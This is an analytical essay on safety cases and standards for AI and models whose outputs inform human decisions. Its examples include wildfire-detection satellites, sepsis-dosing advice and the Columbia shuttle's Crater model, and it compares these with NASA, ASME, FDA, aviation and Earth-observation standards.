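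The evidence on false alerts is much less reassuring. Hawkins and colleagues say that the network "marginally missed" the limit of 52 by the critical standard and met it by the other two. But the limit applies to a whole month, and these counts come from a single pass. Two such passes would produce 54 false alerts by the moderate standard, enough to exceed the limit. This pass was probably exceptional, since 921 detections is almost a fifth of what FIRMS finds in the whole country in an average month. There may be fewer false alerts on a normal day, but the test can't show that the detector meets the monthly limit.

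Other developers face the same difficulty. *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether machine-learning models produce fewer false alarms than existing algorithms for satellites like those in NOAA's system.

### The dispatcher and the damage map

Even perfect evidence about the network would not show that people respond well to its alerts. The University of York accepts that the model cannot tell an uncontrolled fire from other sources of intense heat, so the designers added a compressed image to the text alert to help an expert on the ground tell them apart. Part of the safety argument now depends on that expert, but the safety case contains no test of whether anyone can recognise a farmer's burning brush pile in such an image.

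The AMLAS guidance tells developers to consider human oversight and automation bias when they set requirements. Hawkins and colleagues warn that operators who receive too many false alerts may ignore real ones or switch the system off. But they took the limit of 52 from FIRMS and did not measure how many false alerts operators will tolerate. They leave the fire service's response to a separate safety case for the whole system.

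They also set aside the project's maps of burnt land and damage, describing them as commercial products with "no direct safety impact". The University of York therefore reports a lighter process for the burnt-area maps, in which one team prepared both the training and verification data. In further tests, when smoke or cloud was thick, the software reported damage where there was none.

A damage map can hurt people indirectly, through what people do in response to it. A fire alert doesn't injure anyone directly either, and the developers rightly treat it as safety-critical for this reason. Firefighters can retreat onto burnt ground because little is left there to burn. If smoke made intact woodland look burnt on the map, a crew that trusted the map could retreat into fuel. After the fire, a county might use the map to decide which homes to evacuate before heavy rain, since burnt slopes are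 more likely to shed mud. If the map missed a burnt slope, a family could be left in the path of a landslide.

The University of York gives a better reason for the lighter process, which is that there is time to check a map before delivering it. This is true of a map that an insurer receives a month after a fire, but not of one that a crew opens during the fire. A developer who sells the same map to both needs to repeat the first stage of AMLAS for the crew.

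### Hazard analysis of the whole chain

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, rate AMLAS's treatment of human–AI interaction as "minimal". They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats people and software as parts of one system. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, diagrams who controls what and who informs whom, and then considers how each action could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, too short or too long. Finally, the analyst identifies what could cause each of these problems.

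Applied to the wildfire satellites, the analysis might begin like this:

| Action | How it could be unsafe | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite sends an alert | It sends none for a real fire | The fire started after dark |
| The dispatcher sends a crew | She sends none to a real fire | Earlier alerts from that valley were false |
| The dispatcher sends a crew | She sends it too late | She waited for the compressed image |
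| The crew stays at the fire | It leaves too soon | Cloud hid the fire on the next pass, and somebody took the lack of an alert to mean that the fire was out |

Only the first row concerns a failure of detection. The others can happen even if the network meets every requirement.

Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 unsafe actions and 22 ways they could come about when a clinician uses a diagnostic AI. These include accepting a diagnosis without checking it and dismissing a correct one. The analysis can't show how often any of this happens, or whether a proposed remedy works.

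One remedy that Hagiwara and colleagues propose shows the need for testing. They suggest alerting the clinician when two methods of explaining the AI's output disagree, and treat an agreement score of 0.4 or less as low. On 40 images of skin lesions, the average score for one pair of methods was only 0.13, so most images would have triggered a warning. The case they present as suspicious scored 0.363, well above that average. Clinicians would probably soon ignore a warning that appeared so often, and the design has not yet been tested with users.

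### A safety case for drug doses

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It learned from past patients' records which doses tended to precede survival. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician.

Doctors don't agree on the best doses for sepsis, so the researchers could not require the tool to be right 95% of the time. Instead, they used expert opinion and earlier research to define four decisions that are clearly dangerous:

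- leaving a patient with low blood pressure almost untreated
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is already high
- giving no fluids to a patient who has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid
- giving the maximum amount of fluids to a patient who has already accumulated too much

They then examined 984,269 points in past records and counted how often clinicians had made these decisions and how often the AI would have recommended them. They also retrained the AI with a penalty for each dangerous choice.

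| | Dangerous decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained AI made 12% fewer dangerous choices than the clinicians, but the clinicians may have had good reasons for some of theirs. Most of the decisions counted against them (15,630) left low blood pressure almost untreated. Festor, Jia and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some patients were probably at the end of life. If so, the real gap could be smaller, or even reversed.

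The retrained AI still made 18,929 recommendations that its developers had defined as dangerous. Each definition consists of a few measurements and a dose, so a simple separate check could flag all of these recommendations before a doctor acted on them. The check should flag them rather than block them, because a few patients need unusual treatment.

Comparison with people is often the only available standard for an advisory tool. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term "marginal" for a claim that an AI is no less safe than whatever it replaces. They apply their approach to a government pilot in which an AI replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts. The developers deliberately did not train it on past decisions, because that would have made it agree with human reviewers more often without necessarily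 making its scores more accurate. The AI and the remaining reviewer could still agree because both give higher scores to polished writing, so a low rate of disagreement is limited evidence that either is correct.

### Testing people and the tool together

The safety case for the AI Clinician compared the tool with doctors, but in a hospital a doctor would be using the tool. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested doctor and tool together. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose a dose, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI, and could then change the dose. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the advice.

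The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers' headline figure of 92% also includes doctors who did not stop the unsafe advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. That colleague would probably have stopped it, but a hospital can count on this only if someone senior is available at all hours.

Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of what the doctor's review might achieve. Out of 1,000 recommendations by the retrained AI, about 19 would be dangerous. If doctors stopped 83% of those, about 3 would get through. They would also stop about 284 of the 981 safe recommendations, so only one stop in 19 would prevent a dangerous dose. The other stops would do little harm if the doctor's own dose was just as good, but they would remove much of the AI's benefit if its dose was better.

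The real catch rate could well be lower. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, compared with about 2% in this example, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare. The researchers also made the unsafe doses extreme, and the doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. Colleagues can also weaken the check. Two junior doctors rejected the unsafe advice but gave in when the nurse argued for it.

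The experiment also did not test intermediate cases, such as a dose that is somewhat too high. The Ohio State study of nurses covered a wider range of advice. A fire service could run a similar test using records of past fire seasons. Dispatchers would work through some days without alerts, some with alerts as good as the developer promises, some with many false alerts, and some on which the system missed most of the fires in one valley. The service would record how quickly they sent crews, how many crews they sent to false alarms, and how many real fires they sent no crew to.

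A safety case needs to state the tool's expected performance and how far that performance can fall before dispatchers do better without the tool. The fire service needs the second figure to know when to stop using it.

### Monitoring against what really happened

Hawkins and colleagues plan to compare the satellites' detections with other sources once the system is running. Their trouble with FIRMS suggests that the fire service will need reports from crews as well as data from a second satellite.

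False alerts are easier to monitor than missed fires, because a crew that finds no fire can report that. To find missed fires, the service has to take fires it learned about in other ways, such as phone calls, and check whether the satellites passed over them and sent an alert. This method will probably make the system look better than it is, since people are more likely to report large fires near roads than small ones in remote forest.

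The service should also decide in advance what result will make it act. Suppose the tests with dispatchers show that dispatchers are better off without the system if it misses a fifth of the fires. The service could then investigate whenever the system has missed more than 5 of the last 50 fires in scope. If the system is still finding 95% of fires, a given batch of 50 has about a 4% chance of triggering an unnecessary investigation. If it has fallen to 80%, the batch has about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. A county with few fires might wait more than a year for 50 of them, so it would do better to pool its records with neighbours that have similar terrain.

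When a developer updates the model, the record built up under the old version provides little evidence about the new one. The University of York expects that developers may be able to send revised models to satellites already in orbit. Lee and colleagues recommend treating each update as a new claim, with evidence that the new version performs no worse than the old one and a way to revert if it performs worse. The fire service would also have to restart its count of 50 fires after each update.

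## What do existing standards demand of analysis that others act on?

Long before AI, engineers had to decide what to tell managers about results they did not fully trust. NASA wrote its rules on this in response to an accident in which engineers' doubts did not fully reach the people in charge.

### Columbia and the Crater model

About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to work out whether the damage was dangerous, and concluded that it wasn't. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Spaceflight Now lists the official finding that the foam had critically damaged the wing's front edge.

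The engineers had used a model called Crater, which predicts how deep debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives its equation:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage, and L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the foam. V is the foam's speed at right angles to the surface, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. If the foam's length and diameter both double and its speed stays the same, the predicted depth doubles. Engineers could apply the equation to foam of any size, but they had tested it only with small pieces.

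| | Tested or valid range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Length | Up to 1 inch | About 20 inches |
| Diameter | 0.4–2 inches | 6 inches |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles. But nobody knew whether it would also overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times larger than any in those tests. The engineers also pointed out, correctly, that Crater did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, but nobody had tested that layer against such a large piece either.

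The front edge of the wing had carbon panels instead of tiles. The engineers assessed these with a similar model that others had fitted to ice impacts. It predicted that debris would penetrate the panels at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the engineers' scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They reasoned that the foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

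The engineers overrode both models, so this was not automation bias. They had good reason to distrust the output, but they assumed that any error would be on the safe side.

As with Brazil's list of cleared farms, some of the caveats were then lost at each step as the result moved up the organisation. On the morning of 24 January, the engineers told a manager that they were using Crater far outside its test data and did not know exactly where the foam had hit. An hour later, he summarised their work for the mission's management team without their charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and the angle, but did not say that Crater was outside its range. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

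A clearer briefing might not have saved the crew. The team's chair had already said that they could do little about any damage, and managers had turned down requests for pictures of the wing. But the engineers had been struggling to show that the pictures were "mandatory", and their case would have been stronger if the managers had known that the only available estimate came from a model whose accuracy at that size was unknown.

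### What NASA now requires with a result

*NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, traces how the accident led to a new standard. After the investigation, a NASA team looked for lessons that applied across the agency and called for a standard on how engineers develop, document and use models. NASA's chief engineer added that it should include a way to assess how credible a model is when managers rely on it for critical decisions. NASA issued an interim version in 2006 and the permanent one, NASA-STD-7009, in July 2008.

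The standard governs what engineers report more than how they build their models. Blattnig and colleagues explain that it had to cover fields as different as airflow and radiation, so no single document could prescribe the right method for each. NASA says an earlier version did not apply to models embedded in control software, which its software rules covered. The standard was therefore written largely for models that inform people.

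The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. When engineers report a result to decision-makers, they have to include:

- an estimate of its uncertainty, in numbers or words, or a clear statement that they have none
- explicit warnings about any broken assumptions, exceeded limits or known defects, and how these might affect the result
- an assessment of the model and of how they used it
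- the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model
- the risks of relying on the result, and the reasons for accepting them

Engineers may still use a model outside the conditions in which it was tested, but they must attach a warning to the result. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and with what consequences. For Crater, it might have read, "The foam volume is 400 times the largest tested. The effect on predicted depth is unknown." The manager could still have left the warning out of his summary, but it would have been harder to overlook than a general remark about uncertainty.

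The rule on qualifications also applies to the Columbia case. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used the tool only twice before, and did not consult more experienced colleagues. But the standard only recommends including dissenting technical opinions, so a report could meet its requirements without mentioning the engineers who were uneasy about the carbon panels.

The assessment covers factors such as data quality, with suggested levels from 0 to 4. A model gets 4 for validation only if all its outputs match data from the real system across its full range of operation. A 0 means there is not enough evidence. NASA does not require any particular level, but each project sets its own thresholds and must report any shortfall. A manager can therefore act on a model with very little evidence behind it, but she should know that the evidence is weak.

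These requirements don't include a check that the manager has understood the report. She may receive a page of warnings and a bar chart of credibility levels and still remember only "no burn-through".

### Influence and consequence

It would be wasteful to apply all 43 requirements to every spreadsheet. NASA therefore suggests deciding by two questions: how much the model influences the decision, and how bad a wrong decision could be. Part of its matrix looks like this:

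| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Moderate consequence | Catastrophic consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Little need for the standard | Apply it in full | Apply it in full |
| Moderate | Little need | Project decides | Apply it in full |
| Negligible | Little need | Little need | Project decides |

A model's influence here depends on what other information the decision-maker has. It is "controlling" if the model is the only source, and "negligible" if most of the information comes from observing the real system. A human decides in every case, so the presence of a human does not lower the influence. A fire alert has controlling influence if the dispatcher has no camera, phone call or second satellite, even though only she can send an engine.

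The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) uses the same two questions in V&V 40, its standard for computer models of medical devices. V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that its results match reality. According to the standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), a model's credibility should be proportional to how much a decision relies on it and how serious the consequences would be if that decision were wrong.

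The analyst first defines the question and the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role in answering it. She rates the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, which together make up the model risk. She then sets goals for the evidence, gathers it and judges whether it is good enough. If she can't get the evidence she needs, she can narrow the model's use.

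The rating applies to a particular use of a model, not to the model itself. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues show this by taking one blood pump model through the process for two different uses. The same applies to a classifier that marks burnt ground in satellite images. Suppose an ecologist uses its map to estimate how much forest burnt over a decade. Her estimate may depend heavily on the map, but an error would lead to a wrong figure in a paper, which someone can correct later. She can also remove much of the error by checking a random sample of points and adjusting the total.

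A county then downloads the same map to decide which homes below burnt slopes to evacuate before heavy rain. An error could now kill a family, and a map that estimates the total burnt area well can still be wrong about the slope above their house. The county needs to know how often the classifier misses burnt ground on steep slopes near homes, including under smoke and cloud, and whether the map is recent enough.

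V&V 40 does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, but a calculation can illustrate the principle. Suppose the county accepts that, for at most 1% of burnt slopes, people will be left below because nobody recognised the danger. A geologist may also inspect the slopes that the map leaves unmarked. The table shows how many burnt slopes the classifier would have to mark in a test, without missing any, to support that limit with 95% confidence.

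| Who checks the unmarked slopes | Share the map may miss | Burnt slopes needed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 299 |
| A geologist who finds half of the missed slopes | 2% | 149 |
| A geologist who finds 90% of them | 10% | 29 |

A good independent check can thus replace most of the evidence about the map. In this form, the argument that a human makes a tool safe is sound, but the county has to know how good the check is. To show that the geologist finds at least 90% of the burnt slopes that the map misses, the county would have to test her on 29 of them, and she would have to find them all. She should have the map during the test, because she may look less carefully at a slope that it shows as unburnt. If the county assumes she finds 90% and she actually finds 50%, a map that misses 10% of burnt slopes will leave people below 5% of those slopes, which is five times the limit.

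### The FDA's draft for drug decisions

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar framework for AI in drug regulation, separate from its rules on decision-support software for doctors. It covers AI models whose output supports a regulatory decision about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. The framework does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs, according to Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

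Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes a seven-step process for establishing the credibility of a model's output "for a specific COU [context of use] based on model risk". The company defines the question and the context of use, then assesses the model risk. It plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. As in V&V 40, model risk combines influence and consequence.

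In one of the FDA's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. It wants an AI model to choose which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. If the model alone decides, its influence is high, and so is the consequence of sending the wrong person home. In another example, an AI system checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. The company also measures a sample of vials by other means before releasing the batch, which lowers the AI's influence.

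The framework in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) was still marked as a draft and "Not for implementation" in March 2026. Companies can follow the draft, but it does not bind them. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made it uncertain how quickly the agency's AI strategy would advance.

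The underlying idea has spread to other guidance anyway. *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, by FDA and the European Medicines Agency, includes a risk-based approach and a clear context of use. *Stage 3*, guidance from CMAC, a British centre for research on medicines manufacturing, also bases the evidence it requires on a model's influence and the consequences of an error.

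### Aviation: does anyone check the output?

Aviation has a more specific rule for the tools that engineers use to write and test aircraft software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for such software, a tool needs "qualification" if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. A tool that writes code does not need qualification if engineers put the code through all the usual reviews and tests. DO-330, published in 2011, sets out what the developer must do to qualify a tool.

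When nobody verifies the output, the burden depends on what an error in the tool could do and how critical the aircraft software is. There are five levels, and level 1 is the strictest.

| What an error in the tool could do | Most critical software | Least critical software covered |
|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the aircraft's software | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Miss a fault, when engineers also use the tool's result to skip other checks | Level 4 | Level 5 |
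| Miss a fault | Level 5 | Level 5 |

The exemption for verified output applies only if the engineers follow a defined process with written criteria and keep records of the results. It resembles the argument that a human reviewer makes decision-support AI safe, but a forester who opens an alert and thinks it looks plausible would not meet that standard of verification.

DO-330 also reasonably demands less of tools that can only miss faults, because other tests may still find those faults. This leniency would be a mistake for a fire detector in a remote valley where nobody else is watching for fires. The middle row fits that case better, because it sets stricter demands when people use the tool to justify dropping other checks, as a fire service would if it closed its lookout towers after buying the detector.

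DO-330 covers tools that engineers use on the ground. For AI that pilots, air traffic controllers and others use in their work, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a three-level classification. Level 1 AI assists people, either by helping them gather and analyse information (1A) or by helping them choose what to do (1B). Level 2 AI works in a team with a person and can carry out some actions itself. Level 3 AI acts with much less human involvement. The classification largely follows the functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished.

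In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover level 1 as well as level 2, and consulted on them into early 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA asks developers to justify their training data and show that the model performs as intended in the conditions they designed it for, much as they would under AMLAS. It also asks how people will work with the system, including whether they will get explanations in time to use them.

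Aviation regulators already have experience with that last question. European rules for large aircraft require that cockpit equipment let trained crews do their tasks safely, and manufacturers commonly demonstrate this with pilots in simulators. A similar test of an ice display with an unreliable sensor could have revealed the high rate of stalls that Bragg and colleagues reported.

### Earth observation: grading the data

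The main quality standards for satellite data are narrower. The Quality Assurance Framework for Earth Observation (QA4EO), which the world's space agencies developed through their Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), calls for producers to attach a quality indicator to all data and derived products. Producers have to document how they arrived at the indicator and, where possible, trace it to agreed reference standards, so that users can judge whether the data are fit for their purpose.

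CEOS also has a scale for how thoroughly somebody has validated a map or other product of the land surface.

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Comparison with reference data from a small number of places and times, typically fewer than 30 |
| 2 | Comparison at a larger number of places and times, and checks that the product is consistent |
| 3 | Well-quantified uncertainty across places and times that represent global conditions |
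| 4 | Regular updates of the stage 3 results for new versions and years |

The stage reflects how much users know about a product's errors, so a product at a higher stage doesn't necessarily have fewer of them. Even a stage 4 product can be unreliable where it matters most to a particular user. If 1,000 validation sites around the world include five steep, burnt slopes and the classifier gets all five wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. A county could see the highest stage on the label and not know that the map fails in its canyons.

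ISO 19157, the international standard for the quality of geographic data, gives a common way to describe errors. It covers whether features are missing or superfluous, how far they are from their true positions, whether their classes and dates are correct, and whether the data are consistent. It sets no minimum level for any of these. This makes sense for data with many uses, since an error of 30 metres hardly affects a national total of cleared land but can put a clearing on the wrong farm.

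None of these three makes the required accuracy depend on what happens if the data are wrong. Producers grade the data and leave the decision to the user, who often knows far less about satellite images than they do. An agency could follow all three and still send an evacuation planner a map that she should not use. But following them produces much of the evidence that an approach like V&V 40 needs. A county that knows a map's error rates and how the producer measured them can work out what evidence it still needs before using the map for an evacuation, which is much harder with no quality information.

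### The standards compared

| Standard | What triggers the duty | What developers or analysts must show | Is the user's understanding tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-7009 | A NASA programme adopts it, mainly for critical decisions | Uncertainty, exceeded limits, credibility and risks | No, but the user must receive warnings |
| ASME V&V 40 | Someone uses a model as evidence about a medical device | Credibility that matches influence and consequence | No |
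| FDA draft | An AI output supports a regulatory decision about a drug | Credibility for a specific use, once the draft is final | No general requirement |
| DO-330 | A tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output | That the tool works as required, with more evidence for more serious errors | No |
| EASA proposals, level 1 | AI assists a person in aviation | Sound data and performance, and a design that people can work with | Partly, through human-factors evaluation |
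| QA4EO | A producer supplies satellite data under the framework | A documented and traceable quality indicator | No |
| CEOS stages | A producer claims a stage of validation | Comparison with independent reference data | No |
| ISO 19157 | A producer or customer adopts it | Quality described in standard terms | No |

Only the aviation proposals come close to testing whether people understand what they are given. The others deal mainly with inaccurate reporting and could miss many cases where people misunderstand an accurate report. A producer can state a classifier's specificity correctly, and a customer can still invert the conditional probability, as many people in the Boston survey did with a false positive rate.

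Even the evidence on misreports may be less useful than it sounds. ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* argues that a model can comply with the ASME and NASA standards without giving error figures for the decision at hand. ESRD sells simulation software, so it has an interest in persuading engineers that compliance is not enough, but the criticism is fair to the extent that a project can set itself low thresholds or truthfully report that it has no estimate of uncertainty. If a decision-maker needs to know whether a bridge will hold, a documented "unknown" gives them little more than a reason to look for other evidence.

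### Do such rules slow useful tools?

Meeting these standards takes time, and people may be worse off while they wait. A county that delays a landslide map for another year of testing may spend that year with no map. The paperwork can also be heavy. The draft handbook that NASA (2026) wrote to help engineers apply its standard runs to 175 pages. ASME (2026) has published a separate document to work through V&V 40 for a single part of an artificial knee.

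The Columbia case offers some support for this objection. More capable computer codes could analyse larger pieces of debris but, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Boeing and NASA had not approved them because comparing their results with tests would have taken time. Crater was approved and quick, so the engineers used it on a problem far outside its limits. A demanding approval process had left them with a worse tool when they needed an answer within days.

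Supporters of the standards can reply that the demands grow with the stakes. Under NASA's matrix, an ecologist's map of past fires needs hardly any of this work, and a county that has geologists check every slope needs less evidence than one that relies on the map alone. In an emergency, engineers can use an untested model if they attach the warning. Under that rule, engineers could still have run Crater, and they would have needed only a minute to note that the foam was 400 times too large.

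This reply is convincing for the duty to state a tool's limits, which takes little work because the developer should already know them. It is less convincing for the duty to gather evidence, because a small company may be unable to find 299 burnt slopes above houses, however high the stakes are. Such a company could instead sell the map for a narrower use, such as choosing which slopes geologists visit first, and collect more evidence from their visits.

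Scaling also gives developers a reason to understate a tool's influence. The easiest way is to point to a human reviewer, even if she has no other information or no time to consult it. A county's own records could show this. If officials followed the map on 98 of the last 100 slopes and looked at nothing else, the map's influence was controlling, whatever the developer wrote in the application.

Not every regulator adjusts its demands in this way. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports on a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write its specifications and procedures. The FDA said that an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". National Law Review asks how much review is enough and suggests that a better-validated tool might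 need less. It warns that without a clear answer, staff have little reason to cut back on reviews they could be held responsible for.

That suggestion would reward developers for gathering evidence, which a flat rule does not. But fewer people would be looking for errors, so the company would still need to fully review a random sample of outputs.
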